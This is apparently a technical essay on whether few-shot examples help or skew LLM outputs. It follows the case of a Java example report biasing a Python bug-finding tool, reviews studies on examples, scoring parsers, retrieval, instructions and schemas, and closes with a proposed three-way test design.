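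Aider's prompts include an instruction always to reply in the user's language, which the software fills in, but the sample replies are in English. A French user's request therefore follows an English explanation of how to edit a Flask application. A model that infers what the user wants should follow the instruction and write its explanation in French, while one that copies the examples should sometimes use stock phrases such as "Here is the patch" in English.

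Those phrases would be easy to count, but the count would also need a baseline. Programmers often write in English whatever their first language, and a model may have learned to do the same when writing about code. A fair baseline would use the same request and instruction, once with a sample reply in French and once with no sample reply.

### An experiment that seems to be missing

No published experiment appears to change only the language of a single example while keeping the task, instruction and input the same. The closest studies do not isolate the effect of that change because Athiwaratkun and colleagues used three examples in the target language, *SWE-bench Multimodal* changed the parser along with the prompts, and *ContextBench* published no comparison of its old and new examples.

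The bug in the Java report would suit such an experiment, because a loop can read past the end of a list in most languages. The experimenter could write the same short function in Java, PHP and Python, with the same bug and the same diagnosis. Each version would serve as the example in prompts containing the same set of Python scripts, and a further run would have no example. No version of the report should have a class field, or the Java example would differ from the others in layout as well as language.

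Half of the runs should include a sentence saying that the example's language is arbitrary. This should remove most of the skew only if the skew comes from inference. The experimenter would test the third explanation by counting copied names, Java or PHP syntax, and missed bugs separately.

A small test might miss the effect. Suppose that the tool overlooks 20% of bugs with no example and 25% with the Java one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of scripts needed for each prompt is about

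$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.75\right]}{(0.25 - 0.20)^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

This formula assumes a different set of scripts for each prompt. Using the same scripts for every prompt would usually require fewer scripts, because a script that is hard with one prompt tends to be hard with the others.

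## Whether stronger models are helped or held back by examples

Deleting the Java example would be the easiest way to stop it from skewing the bug-finding tool. This would do little harm if current models write equally good reports from instructions alone. Model developers give differing advice on whether to include examples, mostly without publishing the measurements behind it.

### What developers advise

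Anthropic has published seemingly opposite answers to the question of whether examples help or hold back stronger models. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, recalls that the number one rule for tools used to be giving Claude examples of how to use them. (A tool is a function the model can call, for instance to search files.) Shihipar writes that giving the newest models examples "actually constrains them to a certain exploration space".

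Shihipar recommends putting the guidance into the tool's design instead. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the to-do tool limits an item's status to `pending`, `in_progress` or `completed`. Those values suggest how to use the tool, and the only other guidance is a written instruction to keep one item in progress.

Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and measured no loss on its coding tests. This is weak evidence about examples, because the cut also included rules and repeated instructions. If the examples had been holding the models back badly, one might have expected the scores to rise.

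The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still calls examples "one of the most reliable ways to steer Claude's output format, tone, and structure". It adds that a few good examples improve accuracy and consistency.

I think these mostly concern different uses.

If a prompt includes an example bug report, the developer probably wants every result to have that form. But an example tool call shows only one step towards a result, and the best next step depends on the task. An agent whose prompt shows a search for a function by name may search by name even when reading the error log would be quicker. The example narrows the agent's approach, as it does when the bug-finding tool looks only for Java-like bugs.

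Shihipar even recommends something close to an example for web design, writing that a mock-up of a page generally gives better results than a description. Copying a mock-up's details is mostly correct, because the mock-up shows what the user wants. Shihipar's post still conflicts somewhat with the general guide, which makes no exception for tool use. Neither page gives figures for the effect of examples.

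OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for older reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini, says that they "often don't need few-shot examples to produce good results". It suggests trying a prompt without examples first, then adding a few if the output has complex requirements. It also says the examples should match the instructions closely, because discrepancies may produce poor results. OpenAI's newer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, gives no advice on few-shot examples. It offers written instructions to paste into a prompt, but for visual work it also suggests a reference image to convey details that are hard to put into words.

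Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* is more favourable to examples. It recommends specific and varied ones, always with clear instructions, to "help the model narrow its focus". This sounds like the effect Shihipar describes, presented as an advantage. Narrowing helps only when the right answer is still in the narrower range.

In early 2025, DeepSeek claimed that "few-shot prompting consistently degrades performance" in its reasoning model R1, as quoted by tnn1t1s in *Few-Shot Prompting*. PromptHub describes the same finding. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) was less negative about using a single example, finding that reasoning models consistently did better with one worked example than with several. It also found that step-by-step prompting cut excessive reflection by about 90% in some cases, so a prompt can change how long a model reasons as well as its final answer.

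### Answers that the scoring program cannot read

Examples change the form of an answer, so they can change a model's score without changing how well it does the task. Most benchmarks use a short program to extract the final answer from the model's text. If the program is written for the form shown in the examples, it may mark a correct answer wrong when the answer is in another form.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found a flaw in widely used scoring software for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The prompt told models to put the answer in a box, using mathematical markup, but the software took the last number in the reply as the answer and scored many boxed answers incorrectly. With the original software, prompts with examples consistently scored higher than prompts without them. When the researchers used the number in the box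 instead, the prompts without examples scored higher. They corrected only the scores without examples in that first comparison, but used the corrected method throughout their later tests.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, give a more extreme case. Their examples were worked solutions from GSM8K, each ending with the marker `####` and a number. One scoring method searched the model's reply for that marker. The other asked the model to restate its final answer as a single number. Both methods scored the same solutions, here by Qwen2.5-7B:

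| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy, searching for the marker | Accuracy, asking for the number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 84.5% |

The model learned from the examples to write the marker, and its mathematics got slightly worse. Someone who saw only the middle column would wrongly conclude that it was learning mathematics.

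With one example, 96.5% of the replies had no readable marker, so it did not reliably set even the format. Adding a written instruction about the format reduced that share to 0.7%. It also lowered accuracy, measured by asking for the number, from 86.9% to 83.4%. Writing in the required format may have made the problems slightly harder to solve.

### Worked solutions to mathematics problems

With the scoring corrected, most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested did about as well with worked solutions as without them, or worse. These were open models, mainly from 2024, including the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. The researchers tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, on both GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. When they varied the number of examples, the few gains were around 0.2 percentage points.

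Examples did significantly improve the weaker models, Llama-3.2-1B and the older Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B, even though the corrected scoring gave no credit for better formatting. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these models lacked reasoning patterns that newer ones had already learned in training.

Examples with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max generally worked better than examples with ordinary worked solutions, and sometimes, but not reliably, better than no examples.

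Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples. Replacing half of the examples' tokens with "XXX" rarely did much harm, and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better with the damaged examples. But an unchanged average does not show that a model ignored its examples. In the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B made 183 errors on GSM8K's 1,319 problems without examples and 182 with eight. Yet it missed only 91 problems both times, so the examples fixed 92 answers and spoiled 91. Some of these changes are probably ordinary prompt sensitivity.

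Pushkin and colleagues found that Mathstral-7B, a model trained for mathematics, did clearly worse with examples. It solved 83.8% of GSM8K problems without examples and at most 74.2% with worked solutions from the dataset. Qwen2.5-7B lost less, solving 88.6% without examples and up to 87.6% with them. The paper's text gives 83.4% as this model's best result with examples, but that figure leaves out some of the results in its table.

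Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, improved from 67.3% to as much as 80.3% with examples, but adding only the words "Let's think step by step" raised it to 81.4%. The examples seem to have helped mainly by getting Llama to work through the problem before answering, which the short phrase did just as well.

### Losses on a simple counting task

Examples can also do harm on a task that hardly needs them. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) described a football shootout in which two teams take five shots each. The prompt stated the rules, listed every hit and miss, and asked who won. The seven sets of rules ranged from normal scoring to a point for each miss. Under each set, fourteen models answered 100 questions without examples and 100 with three solved questions that used the same rules.

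Average accuracy fell from 94.6% without examples to 81.8% with them. Under normal scoring it fell by nearly as much, from 96.4% to 84.6%, so the strange rules were not the main cause.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers drew the questions for the second test from the half that models had found harder. But this can explain only part of the loss of accuracy. Without examples, the models got 5.4% of all questions wrong. Even if all those errors were in the harder half, the error rate there would be 10.8%, whereas with examples it was 18.2%.

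DeepSeek-R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1, answered every question correctly without examples, including those in the harder half. With three examples, it got between 88% and 98% right, depending on the rules. Harder questions are therefore not a plausible explanation for the drop. The drop fits DeepSeek's earlier warning about R1.

Not every model lost accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B did about as well with examples as without. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose from 78% to 98% under the rule that the team with the fewest points wins, but fell by between 1 and 6 percentage points under each of the other rules.

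Albright and colleagues do not know what caused the losses, but suggest that the models were unfamiliar with the layout of the examples. The form of the sample answers may also have mattered. Each question asked for reasoning, followed by the answer in curly brackets. If the sample answers were short, they may have led models to count less carefully. The published scores also don't distinguish wrong answers from unreadable ones.

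### Gains in classifying text

Studies of text classification often report F1 instead of accuracy. For a news topic such as Business, precision ($P$) is the share of articles labelled Business that really belong there. Recall ($R$) is the share of all Business articles that received the label. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose there are 50 Business articles, and the model gives that label to 40 articles, 30 of them correctly. Then precision is $P = 0.75$, recall is $R = 0.6$ and $F_1 \approx 0.67$. The scores below are averages over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Some papers multiply F1 by 100.

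*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared prompts containing four examples with prompts containing none, using GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The table gives the change in F1, in points out of 100.

| Task | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, step by step | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, step by step |
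|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | +0.67 | +1.37 | +7.75 | +1.07 |
| Types of question | +0.80 | +1.11 | −3.49 | +9.96 |
| Film reviews | +0.78 | +0.90 | +0.86 | +2.15 |
| Irony in tweets | +0.83 | +3.17 | +16.63 | +12.09 |
| Sarcasm in tweets | +1.02 | +2.93 | +10.33 | +10.14 |

GPT-5.2 gained in all ten comparisons. The smallest gains are close to the variation between repeated runs, but gains in all ten are unlikely to be luck.

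Qwen3-8B gained more, partly because it started low. When answering directly without examples, it got only 32% of the sarcasm questions right, whereas guessing between the two answers would give about 50%. It must have heavily favoured one answer, so the examples probably helped more by correcting that bias than by teaching it to recognise sarcasm.

Examples lowered the model's score only when it sorted questions into six types without reasoning first. Guo and colleagues suggest it overfitted to the examples. Four examples can't show all six types, so a bias towards the answers in the prompt would lower the score. When the model reasoned first, four examples raised its score on the same task by nearly 10 points.

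Guo and colleagues conclude that examples matter less for large models with little room for improvement. The difference between models looks smaller when measured by the share of errors that examples removed. With step-by-step reasoning, examples raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 7.3 for Qwen3-8B, but they cut the errors each model made without examples by an average of 18% and 27%, respectively. Removing nearly a fifth of the errors would be worthwhile for a tool that handles thousands of files.

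### A fall from 0.91 to 0.64

A study from July 2026 found much larger effects in both directions. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics, with up to eight examples in the prompt. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Model | No examples | One | Two | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
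| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The smallest model gained most from one example, and Dwivedi and Soni attribute this gain to the model learning the form of the answer. The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini were not statistically significant. Llama 3.3 70B had the best score of all without examples, and its score fell by 0.27 with two.

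A scoring problem made this loss look even bigger at first. The original scoring program could not read 19.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's replies without examples and 62.0% with two, and F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.37. A corrected program read every reply in both cases and gave the scores in the table, where F1 falls by 0.27 instead of 0.43. Unreadable replies therefore account for a little over a third of the original fall and, by this count, none of the remaining 0.27.

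But the corrected program can still assign a reply to the wrong topic, because it takes the first topic name it finds. It would file a reply beginning "This article about the world's fastest chip" under World, whatever topic the model went on to choose.

The paper's explanation of the unreadable replies also doesn't fit its code. Its sample of such a reply is a sentence that ends with the label World. The original program, as printed, searches for each label anywhere in the reply, so it would have found this one. The sentence also exceeds the 20-token limit that Dwivedi and Soni set for replies, which would have cut it off before the label. The sample may be only an illustration, but the size of the fall remains uncertain until someone checks the raw replies by hand.

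The 95% confidence intervals were 0.86 to 0.94 without examples and 0.57 to 0.69 with two. They do not overlap, so chance in the selection of articles is unlikely to explain the fall. However, the researchers used the same pair of examples throughout, and a different pair might have done less harm.

Two examples can show only two of the four topics, so the model may have overused those two. The partial recovery with five and eight examples, which leave room for all four topics, fits this explanation. The score with one example does not, because one example shows only one topic yet did less harm than two. Dwivedi and Soni propose instead that a few examples make the model deliberate more, while a larger number brings it back to short answers. Counting which topics the model wrongly chose would help test the first explanation, and measuring reply length would help test the second.

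### Which models the results cover

None of these experiments tested Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5, the models for which Anthropic shortened its prompt. GPT-5.2 is the newest model with a known version in the score tables, and it gained from examples. Dwivedi and Soni used the latest Gemini Flash Lite available at the time but didn't give its version number. The mathematics results come mostly from models released in 2024.

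The gains for GPT-5.2 do not contradict Shihipar's remark about tools. A model that picks one of four labels has no sequence of actions to explore, so an example can't narrow its search as it might narrow an agent's. To test the remark, an experimenter would need to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without examples of tool use, and record which tools it tried and whether it succeeded.

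### Any example or the wrong example

Most of these studies compared matching examples with none. The mathematics prompts contained mathematics problems, and the football examples used the same rules as the question. They say little directly about a Java example followed by a Python script. The total loss from a mismatched example has two parts:

$$A_{\text{none}} - A_{\text{mismatched}} = (A_{\text{none}} - A_{\text{matched}}) + (A_{\text{matched}} - A_{\text{mismatched}})$$

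Here $A$ is accuracy on the same set of inputs. For the bug-finding tool, the inputs would be Python scripts, the matched example would be in Python and the mismatched one in Java. The first bracket is the accuracy lost by including any example, even a matching one, and is negative if a matching example helps. The second is the further loss from the mismatch. The developer should delete the example if most of the loss is in the first bracket, but a different example might be better than none if most of it is in the second.

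Pushkin and colleagues come closest to measuring both parts, for a mismatch in style. Besides worked solutions from the dataset, they used solutions that the model itself had written to problems from the same collection, keeping only those with correct final answers. These are the results with one example:

| Model | No example | One in the model's own style | One from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
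| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 81.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

Mathstral lost 2.2 points when given an example in its own style and a further 9.4 when the example was in the dataset's style, so most of its loss came from the mismatch in style. Qwen gained slightly from an example in its own style and lost slightly from one in the dataset's. Llama did best with the dataset's solution, probably because its own solutions were often poorly reasoned even when the final answer was right.

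So a matching style is not always an advantage, and a weaker model may do better with an example unlike its own work. Still, the results for Mathstral and Qwen show that comparing one kind of example with none can't settle whether a model is better off without examples. A mismatch in solution style is milder than one in programming language, and all three models are small by current standards.

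## Whether better examples or instructions remove the skew

If most of the loss comes from the mismatch, the developer of the bug-finding tool has options besides deleting the Java report. They can add examples, match them to each input, vary them, override them with an instruction, or replace them with a bare template. Two narrower remedies for copying are less suited to bug reports: calibration, which works better for short lists of answers, and Manus's varied formatting, which works better for agents' histories.

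### More examples

Adding examples relies on the model to infer what is wanted, and should help only if the new examples differ from the old ones in whatever causes the skew. Adding more Java reports, for example, would probably make the skew worse.

Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, tested how the number of examples affects the sorting of software requirements. A functional requirement describes what a program must do, and a non-functional one describes qualities such as speed or security. For each input, the researchers chose the examples with the most similar wording. On PURE, the larger of their two datasets, the seven models behaved differently as examples were added:

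| Model | Effect of adding examples on PURE |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B | Best at about 5 to 20, then a gradual decline |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Improved, then levelled off |
| Mistral-7B | Kept improving |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Declined from the start |

On the 12-class version of the task in the other dataset, PROMISE, the two LLaMA models and Gemma lost a lot of accuracy when given many examples, while DeepSeek-V3 was still improving between 120 and 160 examples. When the researchers relabelled PROMISE to follow a newer industry standard, every model peaked with fewer examples. They suggest that the new labels were closer to what the models had learned in training.

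The most similar examples went in first, so a longer prompt also contained less relevant ones. The declines could come from either change.

Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues (2025), in *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails*, chose examples at random, which avoids this problem. They had three older Gemini models produce 90,000 translations of programs between six programming languages, with 0, 5, 25, 125 or 625 examples in the prompt. The share of translations that compiled peaked at 5 to 25 examples, though compiling is a weaker test than working correctly. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, 57.4% compiled with no examples, 61.8% with 25 and 57.9% with 625. The share that passed every test also eventually fell from its peak, as more programs crashed or gave wrong results.

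Gemini 1.5 Flash's translations kept getting textually closer to the reference programs as the number of examples rose to 625, even though fewer of the translations compiled. The researchers suggest that the models were picking up superficial patterns. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, each translation also cost more than 21 times as much with 625 examples as with 25.

### Examples matched to each input

Retrieval picks new examples for every request. It prevents the mismatch instead of correcting for it, so it should reduce skew under all three explanations. It usually works like this:

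1. In advance, an embedding model converts each solved example in a collection into a vector, a list of numbers. Similar programs get similar vectors.
2. When a file arrives, the same model converts it into a vector $q$.
3. Software compares $q$ with each stored vector $k$ by their cosine similarity, which is highest when the two point in the same direction:

$$\cos(q, k) = \frac{q \cdot k}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert k \rVert}$$

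4. The examples with the highest scores go into the prompt.

With a good collection of examples, a Python script would mostly retrieve reports on Python. *ContextBench* used a simpler method and chose its examples by file extension.

Hannan and colleagues tested retrieval in October 2025, on the question of whether a program contains a security flaw. One of their datasets, SVEN, has a Python part and a C and C++ part, each half flawed and half sound. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was:

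| Programs | No examples | Random examples | 20 nearest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 in Python | 76.3% | 78.9% | 89.5% |
| 90 in C or C++ | 53.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |

The nearest examples led to eight more correct answers than random ones in Python and three fewer in C and C++, though the drop could easily be chance in a single run. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, scored within a point of guessing on the C and C++ programs with every one of these prompts. The researchers conclude that choosing examples has limited impact for these languages and that further training may be necessary. This fits the view that examples can't give a model an ability it lacks.

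Trad and Chehab reported larger gains on a different task in *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection* (December 2025). They told Gemini 1.5 Flash that a piece of code was flawed and asked which of four types of flaw it had. F1 was 36.4% without examples, 65.7% with ten random examples and 71.4% with ten retrieved ones. The flaws included buffer overflows, which are typical of C, so retrieval may help a model identify the type of flaw in C code even if it does little to help the model notice that a flaw exists.

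Trad and Chehab also tried giving each program the labels of its nearest neighbour, without using a language model. This produced exactly the right set of labels 41.8% of the time, compared with 17.4% for Gemini without examples and 48.6% for Gemini with ten retrieved examples. So a model that only copied from a well-chosen example would do fairly well, and retrieval may make the copied answer right more often without stopping the copying. In the bug-finding tool, a copied file name would still be wrong, even though a copied diagnosis might be correct.

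Retrieval needs no training, but the developer has to collect solved examples in every language the tool accepts, then run a search and send a longer prompt with each request. Both studies measured gains over random examples from the same dataset, and neither included a deliberately mismatched example.

### Varied examples

Varied examples work mainly by changing what the model infers about the task. If every example is a report about Java code, the model may infer that the tool handles only Java, and a single Python report is enough to rule that out. Variety should also reduce some copying, because no single answer dominates the prompt.

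*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) provides some evidence for the second point. It describes tests where all the examples had the same answer but the new question had a different one. On a letter-counting task, OLMo3-7B, an open model, scored close to 0% throughout pretraining. The version with 32 billion weights answered correctly more often, but this ability could suddenly disappear between stages of training.

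Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, held the number of examples fixed and changed only how they chose them. One method took the examples most similar to the input. Another added examples one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest score on

$$\alpha \cdot \text{similarity to the input} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{difference from the examples already chosen}$$

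with $\alpha = 1/2$. They also tested mismatches, by taking the four examples from a different dataset than the questions. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Questions | Source of the examples | Most similar | Similar but varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Same dataset | 93.9% | 92.4% |
| Film reviews | Shopping reviews | 89.5% | 89.6% |
| Common sense | Same dataset | 72.4% | 72.8% |
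| Common sense | School science | 66.7% | 67.7% |

With mismatched examples, the first method scored 4.4 points lower on film reviews and 5.7 points lower on common sense. The varied method recovered 0.1 and 1.0 of those points, respectively. Across both models in these tests, its advantage on mismatched examples ranged from slightly below zero to 1.2 points.

Variety mattered much more when the model had to write database queries about geography. Llama scored 62.8% with the four examples most similar to the question and 71.1% with four that were similar but varied. With four random examples, which were also varied, it scored only 12.5%, because too much variety left it without an example close enough to be useful.

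These researchers varied the content of examples within a dataset but did not vary their programming language. Including one Java report and one Python report in the prompt is a more direct remedy for the bug-finding tool than anything they tested, and it adds only one example.

### Instructions that override the example

The developer could instead keep the Java report and add the instruction "describe the code in the language of the input". This should help mainly if the skew comes from inference.

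*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests what models do when instructions and examples conflict. In one task, the user asked for all answers in JavaScript, but the conversation then contained between 1 and 50 prewritten replies in Python. The researchers then asked a new question and checked which language the model used. They tested 13 models on eight such tasks, including translating into Russian after replies in French and writing casually after formal replies. The table shows some of the averages over the eight tasks.

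| Model | Answers that followed the instruction | Contrary replies at which half or fewer did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 22 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 57% | 43 |
| Kimi K2 | 54% | 11 |
| Qwen3 235B | 32% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 4% | 1 |

After a single contrary reply, 12 of the 13 models still followed the instruction more than half the time, which is encouraging for a prompt with one example. The models were much less reliable when every answer was the same fixed phrase, such as when they had to answer "USA" after replies of "EU". Four models then followed the instruction no more than half the time after one contrary reply. Follow-up tests on three models suggested that models follow the instruction more often when the contrary replies vary than when they are identical. A bug report falls between these cases because its layout is fixed but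 its content changes.

Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.2's average on the eight tasks from 57% to 92%, and Hermes-4's from 4% to 60%. Hermes-4's written reasoning contains signs of both inference and copying. In one case, after 43 French translations, Hermes-4 wrote that the user must have asked for Russian by mistake. In another, it identified "USA" as the right answer and then answered "EU". Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer, but the second case is hard to explain as a misreading of the user's wishes.

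A single contrary sentence can sometimes undo an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to treat one word as meaning another, such as "letter" as meaning "mouse". For a sentence about a cat chasing something small and grey, this kind of instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word, here "letter", from 0% to 59%. After one sentence that used "mouse" in the ordinary way, the model preferred "mouse" again. The same sentence had almost no effect without the instruction. The study tested one fairly small model on completing sentences with a single word, so the effect may be weaker in longer answers or larger models.

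In both experiments, the contrary text came after the instruction, which suggests putting an instruction meant to override an example after that example. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) supports this indirectly, because it tested conflicts between two instructions, not between an instruction and an example. When the instructions appeared inside realistic text, models followed the later one more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and setting.

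When a prompt contains many examples, the wording of its instruction may hardly matter. According to DAIR.AI's summary of de Wynter (2025), *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, prompts with random words in place of the task description did as well as normal prompts once they contained enough examples.

An instruction to override the example takes one sentence, but it addresses only the skew its writer anticipated. A model could follow "describe the code in the language of the input" perfectly and still look only for bugs that occur in Java.

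### Labels that mark an illustration

A label such as "this example only illustrates the format" doesn't have to name the unwanted feature, so it could cover skew that the developer didn't foresee. It works only if the model discounts the example as evidence about the task. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, labels removed the effect of bad advice, but they marked the advice as negative examples or other people's cases. A developer who uses a Java example to show a layout needs the model to ignore the language but still use the layout, which is a finer distinction.

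The closest test is another by Camassa and Shiller, who told six models that the researchers had written the earlier replies and that the model should follow the instruction once those replies ended. In the "USA" test, this raised the average rate of following the instruction from 40% to 48%. Five models improved. Gemma-3 12B gained the most, rising from 14% to 54%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 37% to 46%. But Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%. The results varied so much that the average gain was not statistically significant.

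Camassa and Shiller suggest that Llama's drop was probably noise from the small sample, with 15 trials at each number of replies. That seems unlikely, because even with only 15 trials in total for each prompt, chance would rarely produce a drop from 15 correct answers to about 8. The explanation may have lowered Llama's accuracy, so a label needs testing on the model it will be used with.

### Placeholders and schemas

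If an example mainly supplies form, a description of the form should do the same job without the Java. The developer could replace the whole report with a schema, which lists the fields and what belongs in each:

```
file: <path of the submitted file>
class: <class that contains the bug, or "none">
method: <name of the function or method>
bug: <one sentence>
```

Replacing a real example with placeholders makes the prompt shorter and leaves no real file name to copy. The model can still copy a placeholder into its output, as happened with `some/dir/` in ATheorell's tool. Placeholders in angle brackets are easier to catch, because a program can reject any report that contains them, whereas `some/dir/` looks like a real folder.

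No study seems to have directly compared a schema with a mismatched example. Trad and Chehab's prompt without examples comes fairly close to a schema, since it listed the four allowed labels and how to write them. With this prompt, Gemini's F1 was still only about half its F1 with ten examples. The examples must have supplied something besides the format, perhaps which flaws tend to occur together or how common each one is. Naming flaw types from a fixed list may depend more on such patterns than writing a sentence that describes a bug does.

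A written format can also lower accuracy slightly, as it did in the mathematics tests by Pushkin and colleagues.

### A three-way test

None of these results show which remedy will work for a particular tool and model. The developer can find out with a small test, running the same inputs with no example, a matched example and a mismatched one, and scoring form and correctness separately.

For the bug-finding tool, the inputs could be 100 Python scripts with known bugs, including `collect.py`. All three prompts should contain the schema, because otherwise the model has no way of knowing the layout when there is no example. The mismatched example is the original Java report. The matched one has the same bug in Python:

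```
File: orders.py

def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for i in range(len(prices) + 1):
        result += prices[i]
    return result

Report
file: orders.py
class: none
method: total
bug: the loop reads one element past the end of the list
```

A short program can score the form by checking that the file name is the one the user sent, that the function exists in the script, and that the class is either in the script or "none". To score correctness, a person reads only the `bug` line, without knowing which prompt produced it, and compares it with the known bug.

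A single combined score would not show whether a model got the layout wrong or missed a bug. In tests by Hannan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, given no examples, answered "no" to every C and C++ program from SVEN. Its answers had the right form and half were correct, but it found no flaws. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) also separates knowledge from instruction following. It asks models to depart from a task's usual goal and counts how often they still give the usual correct answer. The developer should also include some scripts without bugs and count false alarms on them, to catch a model that reports a bug in every script.

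Suppose that the 100 scripts with bugs give these invented results:

| Prompt | Correct form | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 88 | 80 |
| Python example | 97 | 82 |
| Java example | 79 | 71 |

Deleting the Java example would gain 9 correct diagnoses, and replacing it with the Python one would gain 11. The Python example also improves the form, so the problem here is the mismatch rather than the use of an example.

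To check that the 11-point difference isn't luck, the developer can look at the scripts where only one of the two prompts led to a correct diagnosis. Suppose that only the Python example worked on 14 scripts and only the Java example on 3. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of

$$p = \frac{2}{2^{17}} \sum_{i=0}^{3} \binom{17}{i} \approx 0.013$$

A 5-point difference from a 9-to-4 split would give $p \approx 0.27$, so a test of this size can detect a large skew but not a small one. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) reports a much clearer result from the same kind of comparison, for a model that controls a robot. Replacing 20 demonstrations of a task with 20 of another task cut the success rate from 26.2% to 0.6%. In all 41 paired trials where the outcomes differed, the model succeeded with the matching demonstrations and failed with the others.

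The developer could also sort the missed bugs by type to see whether the Java example has narrowed the kinds of bug the model looks for. If it has, the developer could list more kinds in the instructions and rerun the test. The same test works for any other remedy, such as an override or a label, if the developer adds it to the prompt with the Java example.

Before switching to the Python example, the developer should also repeat the test with Java files, since the example wouldn't match them. If the tool does worse on those files, it needs an example for each language and can choose between them by file extension.
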